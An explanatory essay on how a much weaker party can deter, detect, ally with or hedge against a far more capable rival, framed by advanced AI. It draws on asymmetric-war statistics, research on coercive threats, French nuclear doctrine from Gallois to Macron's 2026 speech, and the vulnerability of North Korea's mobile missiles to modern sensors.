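# How a much weaker party can respond to a far more capable rival: deterrence, detection, alliance and hedging in the age of advanced AI

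## What a much weaker party can do, and how weaker parties have fared

In international relations, an asymmetric conflict is one between parties of very unequal power. Historians and political scientists have gathered plenty of evidence on how small states coped with living beside empires, and advanced AI has drawn new interest to the subject. A state with a long lead in frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) might turn that lead into weapons, wealth and intelligence that others could not match in time. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could create an even wider gap and make humanity as a whole the weaker party.

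A weaker party is in the hardest position when it cannot match its rival's capabilities in the time that matters and cannot hide its own forces or plans. The first condition rules out winning by strength, because the weaker party cannot build the larger army, outlast its rival in a war of attrition, or play for time until it catches up. It can still harm its rival, which takes far less than parity.

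A party that cannot hide loses surprise, concealed reserves and secret weapons programmes. It also cannot bluff a rival that reads its cabinet papers, though a threat it does mean to carry out may become more credible, since the rival can check that it is serious. It can still use whatever works in full view. Most weak parties in history faced a far stronger rival but could still hide most of what they did, with the help of a forest, a border or a cipher, so the historical record is harder to apply than it looks.

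### Deterrence, detection, alliance, hedging and acquiescence

Deterrence prevents an act by changing what the other side expects from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain. A tenant who could never outspend his landlord can still threaten a court case that would cost the landlord more than the deposit in dispute. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does with bicycle theft. A widening gap in capability weakens denial first, because a thief with better tools can break more locks, while the force of a punishment depends on what he has to lose.

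Detection means finding out what the rival is doing early enough to act on it. A party can sometimes do this without equal strength or even good satellites. Western intelligence services missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, and learned its true extent from defectors. Detection alone does not stop a rival, so it has to support some other response.

A weaker party can ally with a stronger one for protection. Since the Second World War, many states without nuclear weapons have lived under the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise by the United States to defend them with its own arsenal. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, points out that the protector risks annihilation on behalf of another country, and that its promise is less believable the less vital the ally is to it.

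Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers, or keeping several options open, to limit the loss if one fails. A factory that buys the same part from two suppliers is hedging. It pays more than it would with one, and neither supplier gives it preferential treatment.

The weaker party can also choose to do little. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, put this option first in an early list of responses. He imagined a state with convincing evidence that a rival was more than 75 percent likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could acquiesce, accepting that the rival would deploy and doing little beyond trying to persuade it to change course. It could also seek an agreement before deployment or threaten coercion, which ranged from sanctions through sabotage to air strikes. Acquiescence carries no risk of war, but it leaves the rival to decide alone how carefully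 to test its system and what to use it for.

Belfield expected most low- and middle-income countries to acquiesce. He thought great powers were unlikely to, though he found precedents. Britain gave way to American leadership in the mid-twentieth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was acquiring the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. He tentatively preferred an agreement. His analysis makes the strong assumption that each state knows how far its rival has progressed.

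### Credibility, red lines and the commitment problem

Credibility is how far the other side believes that a threat or promise would be carried out. According to Defense Priorities, a deterrent threat requires the adversary to perceive both the capability and the will to carry it out, and to believe that it will not suffer if it holds back. Because perception matters more here than fact, a government can be ready to fight and still fail to deter a rival that doubts it.

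A red line is an act announced in advance as the one that will trigger a response. In one of the best-known Cold War cases, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned the United States in 1950 not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington discounted the warning, American troops crossed, and China entered the war. Drawing a red line makes a threat precise, but it doesn't make the rival believe it. The rival also learns what it can do safely just short of the line, which is a serious drawback for a party that can withstand few confrontations.

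A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep its promises. In the autumn of 1939, as the military historian Ziemke recounts, Stalin coerced Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into agreements within about a week and a half. They let in Soviet garrisons, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. The agreements could not have prevented this, because the garrisons left the Baltic states even less able to resist. Fear of such an outcome can keep a weak state from accepting terms that both sides would prefer to war. It can also tempt a state that expects to fall behind to launch a preventive attack before its position worsens.

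*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) makes the general argument that a coercer needs both a believable threat to punish defiance and a believable promise to spare those who comply. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. A very strong state therefore has to earn a reputation for restraint before others will trust its terms. The supporting evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China, so it bears directly on how citizens reason about a hypothetical crisis and only indirectly on governments.

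### The record in war

If power decided wars, very weak sides would almost never win them. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) tested this on 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. It measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because large states have commitments elsewhere. It included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, or ten times before halving. In 1965, the United States had 194 million people and about 2.5 million in uniform, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam, a ratio of roughly 49 to 1 after halving.

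Weak sides won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and they won more often as the two centuries went on. In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that strong sides lose because they care less. Their survival is not at stake, so their publics or elites tire of the fight first. Arreguín-Toft thought this was true of some wars but did not explain why others end before anyone has time to tire. He argued that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match up.

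He sorted strategies into two approaches. A direct approach, which includes conventional attack and defence, targets the enemy's armed forces to reduce its capacity to fight. An indirect approach targets the enemy's will. For the weak side that means guerrilla war, and for the strong side it means what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weak side won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed.

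Using the opposite approach helps the weaker side by prolonging the war, as when guerrillas avoid battle with a conventional army, whereas superior strength takes effect without delay if both sides fight the same way. Wars of opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others. As a war drags on, leaders who promised a quick victory have to escalate or look incompetent, and the political fatigue that Mack described sets in.

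The 63 percent figure comes from only 22 wars in the article's appendix in which the approaches differed. The weak side won 14 of them, and counting three of those wins as losses would reduce its share to half. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong. This is defensible, since a defender that has not been beaten has kept most of what it fought for, but it overstates the weak side's success if "won" is taken literally.

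Oddly, the appendix puts four famous guerrilla wars, in French Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, among the wars of similar approaches, in which the theory predicts that the weak will lose. A footnote to the same article contradicts this for Vietnam, placing that war in the opposite group. Either the wars were miscoded, or the theory underestimates how often guerrillas can outlast an enemy that has turned to barbarism. Algeria suggests the second explanation, since France won the Battle of Algiers in 1957 with the help of torture but abandoned its claim to the country within four years.

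Arreguín-Toft says his figures can support only a correlation between strategy and outcome. Peoples with mountains, a friendly border and villagers willing to feed them tend to be the ones who take up guerrilla war, and the same assets might have saved them under another strategy. He did check one rival explanation, foreign help. Weak sides that had none were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched.

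The larger problem with applying these data to a gap in capability is how they measure power. The measure counts people and soldiers but not technology, so Japan is classed as the weak side in its victories over China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, and so is Israel in 1967. None of these winners was far behind its opponent in the quality of its weapons or training. A party whose rival had a long lead in AI would be behind in capability itself, so it would have less in common with these winners than the table suggests.

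### Guerrilla war without hiding places

Guerrilla war is the best-known way for the weak to win. It depends on not being found, because a guerrilla force survives by fighting only when it chooses to, and it cannot choose if the enemy always knows where it is. Arreguín-Toft lists two requirements, a sanctuary and a population that supplies food, recruits and information. The sanctuary may be physical, such as swamp, jungle or mountains, or political, such as a border region that a sympathetic state controls.

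The article describes a weaker party that lost its hiding place. From 1830 the Russian empire fought the Murids, the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, who attacked Russian columns from the beech forests of Chechnya and withdrew before the Russians could counterattack. The Russians made little headway for decades, but eventually they cut down the forest. By 1859 they could bring heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

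The United States took a more selective approach in Vietnam. Under the Phoenix programme, it used intelligence to identify and kill the leaders of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. The military considered this the most successful American initiative of the war. Nguyen Co Thach, who later became Vietnam's foreign minister, conceded that it had wiped out many bases and driven units into Cambodia. Mao had compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea, and Arreguín-Toft remarks in a footnote that one way to beat guerrillas is to make the sea transparent. He classed this as barbarism because, in the cases he knew, it meant destroying the land people lived on. Good enough sensors, with software to interpret their data, might expose guerrillas without destroying the land.

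Precise detection would also leave guerrillas with fewer recruits. Conventional armies kill civilians because they cannot tell them from fighters, and those deaths drive people to join the guerrillas. Delay might stop working too. It wears down a rival that loses lives, money and votes with every month of war, and a rival whose machines did most of the fighting would lose much less.

If a weak side can no longer defend itself indirectly, it has to fight the same way as its rival. Weak sides won or held out in 24 percent of the wars fought that way. That figure is probably too generous, because it includes Japan and Israel, and the other weak winners could still conceal troop movements and plans. Political sanctuary holds up better than physical sanctuary. The units in Cambodia were safer there even when the Americans knew roughly where they were, because crossing the border carried political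 risks. This protection depends on a third party and on the rival's reluctance to widen the war, so it resembles alliance.

### The record of threats

A strong state usually threatens a weaker one before going to war, and weak states also fare better against these threats than one would expect. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, examines why. He studies compellence, which uses threats to make the other side change something, whereas deterrence uses them to keep things as they are. The counts come from his dataset in Sechser (2011), *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. It contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force if refused.

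The targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41 percent. Threatening states with the larger military budget succeeded in 36 percent of cases (59 of 163), compared with 60 percent (28 of 47) for those without. Nuclear powers facing states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 attempts, or 18 percent. Threats accompanied by troop movements or manoeuvres worked half the time, compared with one time in eight for those without. Other sources also report low success rates. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the rate for compellence at 35 percent, and according to Brown University's page on Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, strong states prevail only a third of the time.

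Sechser's explanation is based on reputation. A state that gives in once shows that it can be pushed, and the stronger the challenger, the more the state has to fear a second demand. By giving in to a very strong challenger, it therefore stands to lose more than the thing demanded. A shrewd challenger would ask for less or offer something in return. Sechser uses a bargaining model to argue that strength makes challengers likely to underestimate how much the target stands to lose, so they offer too little and the target refuses.

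This protection, like the guerrilla's, depends partly on concealment. The strong state errs because it does not know how much the other side would lose by yielding. A rival with full access to the weaker party's deliberations could work out the smallest concession that party would accept and offer exactly that. Pauly's explanation would hold even if the rival had that access. In his account, targets resist because they expect punishment whether or not they comply, and a wider gap in power makes that expectation more reasonable. This explains why weaker parties refuse, but it does not show that refusing goes well for them.

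*Coercion, Survival, and War* offers a competing account of the refusals. It holds that some demands are so severe that no rational government could agree to them, because conceding would endanger the state's survival. The book draws on thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, and suggests that Washington sometimes made such demands knowingly, to limit the diplomatic and political damage of going to war. On this view, some of the threats were never meant to work, and misjudged reputations have little to do with the low success rate.

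Sechser warns that his comparisons are simple and don't control for what was at stake or how the crisis arose. The 36 percent figure also covers states whose military budgets were larger by any margin, not only those that were far stronger. The political scientist Kroenig disputes Sechser's related work with Matthew Fuhrmann and finds that a larger nuclear arsenal does help in a crisis.

The harder objection concerns which cases get into the data. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps in the nuclear dispute have neglected strategic selection. States that see a crisis coming can stay out of it, and those that go ahead tend to be evenly matched. A weak government that gives way at the first hint never receives an explicit threat, and Sechser deliberately left out implicit demands to be sure that both sides understood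 what the challenger wanted. His count therefore omits quiet compliance, which is probably most common where the gap between the parties is widest.

Selection also explains why the 60 percent success rate of the lower-spending challengers offers little reassurance, since a weak state seldom threatens a stronger one unless it already expects to get its way. It is even harder to measure how often weak states succeed at deterrence. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticized two prominent studies on the grounds that deterrence successes are difficult to identify, because researchers have to infer whether the would-be attacker ever intended to attack.

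Sechser illustrates his model with Finland in 1939, a case in which judging who succeeded depends on what one counts. On 12 October, after his success with the Baltic states, Stalin offered the Finns a mutual assistance pact and asked for extensive territory in exchange. By Ziemke's account, they thought the pact as dangerous to their independence as the loss of land. They refused, fought the Winter War, lost it in March 1940 and gave up more territory than Moscow had first requested. Yet Helsinki, London and Moscow were the only capitals among Europe's warring nations to escape foreign occupation, as Moore notes in *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, an interview with the Finnish historian. After 1944 Finland kept its independence by adapting its foreign policy to Soviet demands and, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Rentola's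 history of the period, to Moscow's presumed wishes. The case is a Soviet failure in 1939 in a count of threats and a Soviet victory in 1940 in Arreguín-Toft's appendix, but neither includes Finland's long deference afterwards.

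## France's nuclear force against the Soviet Union

Unlike Finland, which deferred to the Soviet Union, France threatened to destroy Soviet cities. It exploded its first atomic device in the Sahara in February 1960. Its first nuclear bomber went on alert in 1964, fifteen years after the first Soviet atomic test and eleven years after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. The *force de frappe* (strike force) was never going to equal the Soviet arsenal, and French doctrine did not require it to.

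The doctrine is deterrence of the strong by the weak, *dissuasion du faible au fort*. In *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, Fried credits the theory to Pierre Gallois, an air force general who had served at NATO's European headquarters. In GBH's *Interview with Pierre M. Gallois, 1986* (1986), Gallois recalled making the case for a French bomb to Prime Minister Guy Mollet and to General Charles de Gaulle, who governed France from 1958 to 1969. Gallois (1960) set out the argument in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire*, known in English as *The Balance of Terror*.

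### Gallois's argument

Until the late 1950s, the United States could threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack at little risk to its own cities. That changed in 1957, when the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach America. Gallois doubted that any state would now invite its own destruction to save another, and he thought an aggressor would doubt it too. He concluded that every leading state needed its own nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (1964) reported that de Gaulle took the same position in April 1964, saying that for France to go without them would be "to attract the lightning after having thrown away the lightning rod".

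Gallois thought a small force could be enough because it only had to be proportional to the value of what it defended. The Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, he reasoned, but it would hardly accept that loss for France. He applied the same reasoning to Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in November 1956. If the Hungarian government had been able to inflict just three "Hiroshimas" on the Soviet Union, he wrote, Moscow would probably have negotiated.

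France openly targeted Soviet cities. It rejected counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's weapons, because it had too few bombs to disarm the Soviet Union and because it wanted the threat to be as dreadful as possible.

### Damage against gain

The argument can be written as a condition. Let *G* be what the attacker expects to gain, *D* the damage it would suffer in retaliation, and *p* the probability, in the attacker's own estimate, that retaliation would follow. The threat deters if

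*p* × *D* > *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* / *D*.

With a gain of 10 and damage of 60, the probability of that damage, *p*, has to exceed one sixth, or about 17 percent, to deter an attack. At 10 percent, the expected damage is 6, so attacking is still worthwhile, but at 20 percent it rises to 12, which is more than the gain. The formula appeals to a weaker party because it does not include the attacker's own arsenal. A stronger attacker can still lower *p* by destroying the defender's weapons before launch or shooting them down on the way.

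According to Kirkus Reviews, an American book-review magazine, Gallois defined dissuasion as the value of the instruments multiplied by the threatened nation's intention to use them, so if either is zero, there is no dissuasion. The probability *p* is similarly the product of the chance that the weapons survive and get through and the chance that a leader orders their use. If the weapons have an even chance of getting through, deterrence requires the attacker to believe that the chance of the order is above one third. If they have one chance in ten, even a leader certain to fire cannot deter, because the expected damage is only 6.

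Gallois's rule that a smaller prize needs a smaller force works only if the defender's will to retaliate does not shrink faster than the prize. Suppose the attacker wants only a strip of territory worth 1. The chance of retaliation needed to deter it falls to one in sixty, but the defender also has less reason to fire, because firing would mean trading the whole country for the strip. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at one in a hundred, it takes the land.

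A threat to retaliate is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicide. An attacker has reason to believe that a government whose cities are already in ruins would fire back, because it has little left to lose, but a government facing invasion by tanks would be choosing annihilation over occupation if it fired. Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of the French atomic energy agency, warned de Gaulle of this in a top-secret note in July 1959. *Unfit for purpose*, a study by Pelopidas and Philippe of the French programme up to 1974, quotes the note. Perrin wrote that even under threat of invasion, France could not be the first to use strategic weapons, because a few tens of hydrogen bombs might wipe it out as a nation. Hungary was in that position in 1956, and a middle power that threatened nuclear war over a rival's AI project would be too.

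Gallois answered that an attacker could be deterred without believing that France would fire, as long as it could not be completely sure that France wouldn't. This is true only when the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage exceeds the attacker's gain. If the gain is 10 and the damage is 60, a 5 percent chance is too small to deter, but if the damage is 1,000, any chance above 1 percent is enough. Gallois's argument therefore depended heavily on how much harm the French force could do.

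### The force France built

In the mid-1960s the force consisted of Mirage IV bombers. France built 40 bombs for them and assigned 36 of the bombers to front-line squadrons, with 12 American tankers to refuel them in the air. By 1972 France also had 18 ballistic missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in the south-east, and by 1974 its third missile submarine had entered service.

Pelopidas and Philippe traced the number of bombers to an air staff note of April 1959. The staff assumed a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities, in which France would need about 40 bombers to attack two of them. Attacking alone would have taken at least 316 bombers, which the staff dismissed as not credible. The supposedly independent force was therefore about the right size for a war fought alongside allies, although Gallois thought France could not count on their help.

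The Mirage IV could not reach Moscow either. The planned route from the air base at Cambrai was about 1,650 miles, but the bomber could fly at most 860 miles on its own fuel, and refuelling added only about 300. A year after the aircraft entered service, better Soviet anti-aircraft missiles forced it to attack at low altitude, which halved its range. Gallois, head of sales at the manufacturer, Dassault, told an American intelligence source in 1963 that the bomber force was already obsolete.

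The bombs were also too weak for the task de Gaulle had set. In 1962 and 1963 he spoke of killing a quarter or half of the Russian population, which Pelopidas and Philippe put at 30 to 60 million people. They estimate that one French bomb would have killed 40,000 to 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. Even if all 36 bombers had each reached a different city and killed 130,000 people there, the toll would have been under five million. The American columnist Joseph Alsop expected only one aircraft to reach its target.

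De Gaulle's figure may have been far higher than deterrence required. He also believed it was enough to be able to tear an arm off the aggressor, and Gallois thought three Hiroshima-sized bombs would have saved Hungary. A Soviet leader might well have decided that France was not worth losing Leningrad. Whether France could do enough damage to deter an attack was therefore in dispute, but the poor odds of its weapons surviving one were harder to dismiss.

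An enemy can locate airfields and missile silos in advance, and France had no system to warn of incoming missiles. In 1972 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that a Soviet surprise attack would very probably destroy all 18 silos, and that the bombers' prospects were very poor even if they had dispersed. France could use such a force only in a first strike, and the committee found it "virtually impossible to visualise" France making one.

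Submarines were central to the case for France's deterrent because they were hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. A submarine at sea can wait out an attack and fire afterwards, when the threat is most believable. With three of them, France could hope to keep one on patrol at all times. Pelopidas and Philippe date a credible force to 1974 at the earliest for this reason, though they add that some documents cast doubt even on that date. Because France could not match Soviet forces, its strategy of the weak came to depend on keeping its submarines hidden, which modern detection methods may make harder.

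### Drawing in the United States

French officials also thought the force could be useful without doing much damage. Hervé Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote to his foreign minister in May 1962 that its main purpose was to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle called it "the starter" in a conversation with one of his ministers. In a May 1963 note, he wrote that France must strike Russia as soon as it was attacked. He thought this might deter by itself, and might also bring the Americans to use the only really effective means of defending Europe before it was too late.

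The reasoning was presumably that if one NATO country hit the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, Moscow could not be sure the others would hold back. Moscow might then strike American forces as a precaution, and Washington would have to decide whether to wait for that strike. Pelopidas and Philippe call this a catalytic posture.

A French force too weak to deter by itself could still deter by making a much larger war slightly more likely. Suppose the force can do damage of only 6, less than the Soviet gain of 10, and has an even chance of being used successfully. Its expected damage is 3, far too little to deter. But if American retaliation would do damage of 600, the French threat becomes sufficient when a French strike has just over a 2 percent chance of bringing the Americans in.

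Moscow may have seen the French force in those terms. In 1965 Soviet analysts described it as a "trump card" that Paris was playing against its own allies. The catalytic strategy is weak because it depends on an ally that has good reason to resist being dragged into a war. That ally can restrain its partner or announce in advance that it will stay out. The strategy also fits badly with France's public argument for its weapons, which was that nobody could be sure the Americans would intervene.

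### The objections of the 1960s

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, condemned small national nuclear forces in a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962). If nuclear war came, he wanted NATO to aim at Soviet forces and hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities later, so that the Soviet Union would have a strong reason to spare Western cities. An ally that bombed Leningrad on the first day would ruin this plan, so he wanted all the alliance's nuclear forces under central control.

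He also argued that small nuclear forces made poor deterrents. Using one against the cities of a major nuclear power would be "tantamount to suicide", while using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. If the Soviet Union thought such a force might be used independently, it would have a reason to destroy the force first. He called small independent forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent".

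The best French reply was that the charge of suicide also applied to the American guarantee. General Paul Stehlin, a former chief of the French air staff, wrote that what mattered was how far the Russians believed the American promise. McNamara doubted that French weapons would get through, and the French doubted that an American leader would order a nuclear strike. Both doubts were reasonable, and one did not rule out the other.

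De Gaulle answered the complaint about the force's size by saying it would grow. Pierre Messmer, his armies minister, recalled in GBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that de Gaulle admitted the force was weak at first but expected it to become strong enough to discourage an attacker. Messmer thought events had proved de Gaulle right. That answer does not cover the decade before the submarines were ready, when the force was too vulnerable to survive an attack and, if McNamara was right, might have invited one.

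The philosopher and commentator Raymond Aron was a more sympathetic critic. When the American columnist Walter Lippmann compared the alliance to a car on a mountain road that only one person could safely drive, Aron replied that this required Europeans to have complete faith in a driver whose intentions they did not know. But he thought the French doctrine was out of date and preferred McNamara's more flexible strategy. Wodka-Gallien writes in *Pérennité des forces aériennes stratégiques* that Aron accepted nuclear forces only if they were American and part of the alliance. This overstates his Atlanticism, since he also wanted Washington to share nuclear technology with its allies and hoped that a united Europe would one day defend itself.

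Aron complained in 1963 that de Gaulle had never discussed atomic strategy in any meaningful detail. A follower of Gallois could answer that vagueness keeps an attacker guessing. That is true of vagueness about when France would fire, but France could not keep the Soviet Union guessing about what its weapons could do, because the Western press had reported the bombers' short range.

### Inferring deterrence from peace

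The Soviet Union never attacked France, either before or after France acquired nuclear weapons, and it never attacked West Germany, which had none of its own. Both countries had American protection, and Moscow may not have wanted to invade either. According to GBH's archive summary of the Messmer interview (1986), de Gaulle did not consider the Soviet threat significant at the time. He wanted the weapons for independence and for dangers he expected to arise eventually.

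The peace therefore does little to show whether French weapons deterred an attack or there was no attack to deter. Lebow and Stein raised the same problem about deterrence studies in general. Kissinger (1962), writing in a French journal during the debate, warned that people take the apparent success of a past policy as proof that it was correct, and then fail to change it when technology changes.

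Soviet evidence would be more useful. Pelopidas and Philippe found little sign that Moscow considered the force a credible means of retaliation. A Soviet embassy report of March 1964 noted the view, common in the United States and among French politicians, that the force could not play a significant role for some years. In 1970, by one account, Leonid Brezhnev invited President Pompidou to turn a launch key and told him that he had just destroyed France. This evidence is thin, and none of it covers the submarine force after 1974.

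France had a vulnerable nuclear force for about ten years and nobody attacked it, which counts slightly against McNamara's warning that a small force would invite attack. But his warning applied only if Moscow believed that France might use the force independently, and Moscow apparently did not believe this.

### French doctrine in 2026

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, President Emmanuel Macron announced the largest change to the doctrine in decades. He spoke in front of *Le Téméraire*, a submarine about to go to sea. In the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he called it the ultimate guardian of French freedom, so the argument still depends on a submarine that nobody can find. France will add warheads for the first time since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, and will stop publishing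 the size of its arsenal, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dissuasion nucléaire « avancée »*.

The new element is "forward deterrence", which involves allies in French nuclear exercises. France may also temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). The president alone would still decide whether to fire. Barone's *More warheads, less transparency* (2026) notes that France will not define its vital interests jointly with its partners. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the policy as updated Gaullist doctrine, intended partly to keep other European states from seeking their own nuclear weapons.

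Macron said that a "rigid guarantee" to the allies would be imprudent. Fayet (2026) observes that the lack of one may limit how much the new policy deters, although no ally has yet complained. France, like the United States in the 1960s, is now a nuclear power asking others to rely on its protection. An attacker could doubt a French promise to defend Poland for the same reasons Gallois doubted American promises.

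## North Korea's missiles and the loss of hiding places

North Korea relies mainly on truck-mounted missiles that it hides in its mountains, and it has no submarine fleet to match France's. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses the country to show how much nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, as long as it has a second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons that have survived an attack.

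### How a small arsenal survives

In a 2023 paper, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press gives three reasons why a nuclear state is hard to disarm. Its weapons are small enough to hide, each is so destructive that an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them, and missile defences let some missiles through. A government can make its weapons more likely to survive an attack by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos or bunkers), by moving and hiding them, or by building more than an attacker can destroy.

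A poor state can best protect its missiles by hiding them. Silos are fixed, so they need more concrete whenever enemy missiles improve, and building more missiles means building more warheads. A truck that could be in any of a dozen tunnels forces the enemy to watch all of them. Trucks are also easier to command than submarines. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) notes that sending launch orders to a submerged submarine is difficult, and that the United States has worked hard to make it possible.

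Unlike American missile bases, North Korea's are small and rudimentary, with few paved roads, according to CSIS, the Washington think tank. Most are in narrow dead-end valleys, where underground facilities house the launch vehicles. According to Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive*, the country's war plans assume that enemy aircraft would quickly control its airspace and start hunting the missiles. The vehicles would therefore leave their tunnels at a moment's notice and scatter onto the roads, where they would be easiest to find.

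### Accuracy against hardening

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was undermining both hardening and hiding, while cuts to arsenals since the Cold War had reduced the protection that numbers gave. Greater accuracy undermines hardening because a reinforced silo can withstand a nuclear explosion some distance away but not one very close to it. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent according to Lieber and Press's summary of their work, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center), or 80 percent according to *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (Inside Science, 2017). Even at 80 percent, two warheads would destroy the silo 96 percent of the time, if their failures are independent.

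Land-based missiles improved less because they were already fairly accurate. Press calculates that two Minuteman III warheads had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. He assumes a yield of 335 kilotons, a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, and a median miss that falls from 183 metres to 120. He adds that upgrades have since cut the miss to about 60 metres, but this figure is not entirely literal, because his footnote shows that the upgrade was a new fuze. According to Postol (2017), the fuze detonates a warhead above the target when it would otherwise fly over and land too far away. This makes the missile more likely to destroy its target without making it more accurate.

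If two warheads together destroy a silo 96 percent of the time, each one alone would do so 80 percent of the time. Sending two against each of 200 silos would leave about eight intact, and sending three would leave one or two. Planners used to stop at two because one explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead, an effect called fratricide. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has largely removed this limit, making a complete disarming strike conceivable even against a large arsenal.

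Better accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller weapons. The destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance makes a warhead with one-eighth of the yield equally effective. A smaller warhead can explode high enough to produce little fallout. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that the prospect of few civilian deaths makes a first strike more attractive, especially in a crisis. For North Korea, a shelter at a known location offers less protection every decade. Deep tunnels may hold up better than silos, but an attacker can trap a missile truck inside by collapsing the entrance.

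### Watching the roads

Lieber and Press's second argument was that better sensors had made mobile missiles easier to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors, and could send their data to commanders much faster. To test what this meant for a small country, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover. They concluded that the country's launchers were vulnerable to detection and destruction. They acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

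Coverage sets an upper limit on what an attacker could find. Even when a radar can scan a road, the attacker still has to distinguish a missile truck from a timber lorry. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour can also be 15 kilometres away half an hour later, so the attacker needs either continuous observation or a weapon already close by. In the Inside Science article, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korean weapons, doubted that the United States could combine so much data reliably and deliver it in time. He also expected North Korea to take countermeasures.

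One countermeasure is to move missiles when no satellite can see them. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes a program that simulated those orbits to work out when a site would be in view. Tracking commercial satellites this way is feasible, but military ones can manoeuvre without having to report it. In July 2017, American intelligence spotted launch equipment for a long-range missile at Kusong, and officials told reporters that a test was probably coming. North Korea fired from another province, at night, when many satellites could not observe the site. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* recounts the episode and cites a government source who said the change did not fool the United States.

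### Sensors and missiles since 2017

Radar has removed some of the protection that darkness and roofs used to give. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) reported that commercial radar satellites had revealed a North Korean missile submarine and its test barge at the Sinpo naval base, under an awning that hid both from ordinary cameras. In 2023, Press listed sensors that pick up vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radiation, drones that circle for long periods outside enemy airspace, and AI that sorts launchers from background noise. He stressed that analysts should judge these as a system. During the Cold War, the United States learned where Soviet submarines went in peacetime, placed sensors along those routes and practised following them.

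Analysts can find and measure buildings in imagery, but they often still have to infer what is inside. In July 2026, analysts found new drive-through buildings near the border with South Korea. Joseph Bermudez of CSIS told Radio Free Asia that the buildings were more likely to house rocket launchers than larger missile trucks (*North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say*, 2026). He inferred this from the turning radius of the access roads.

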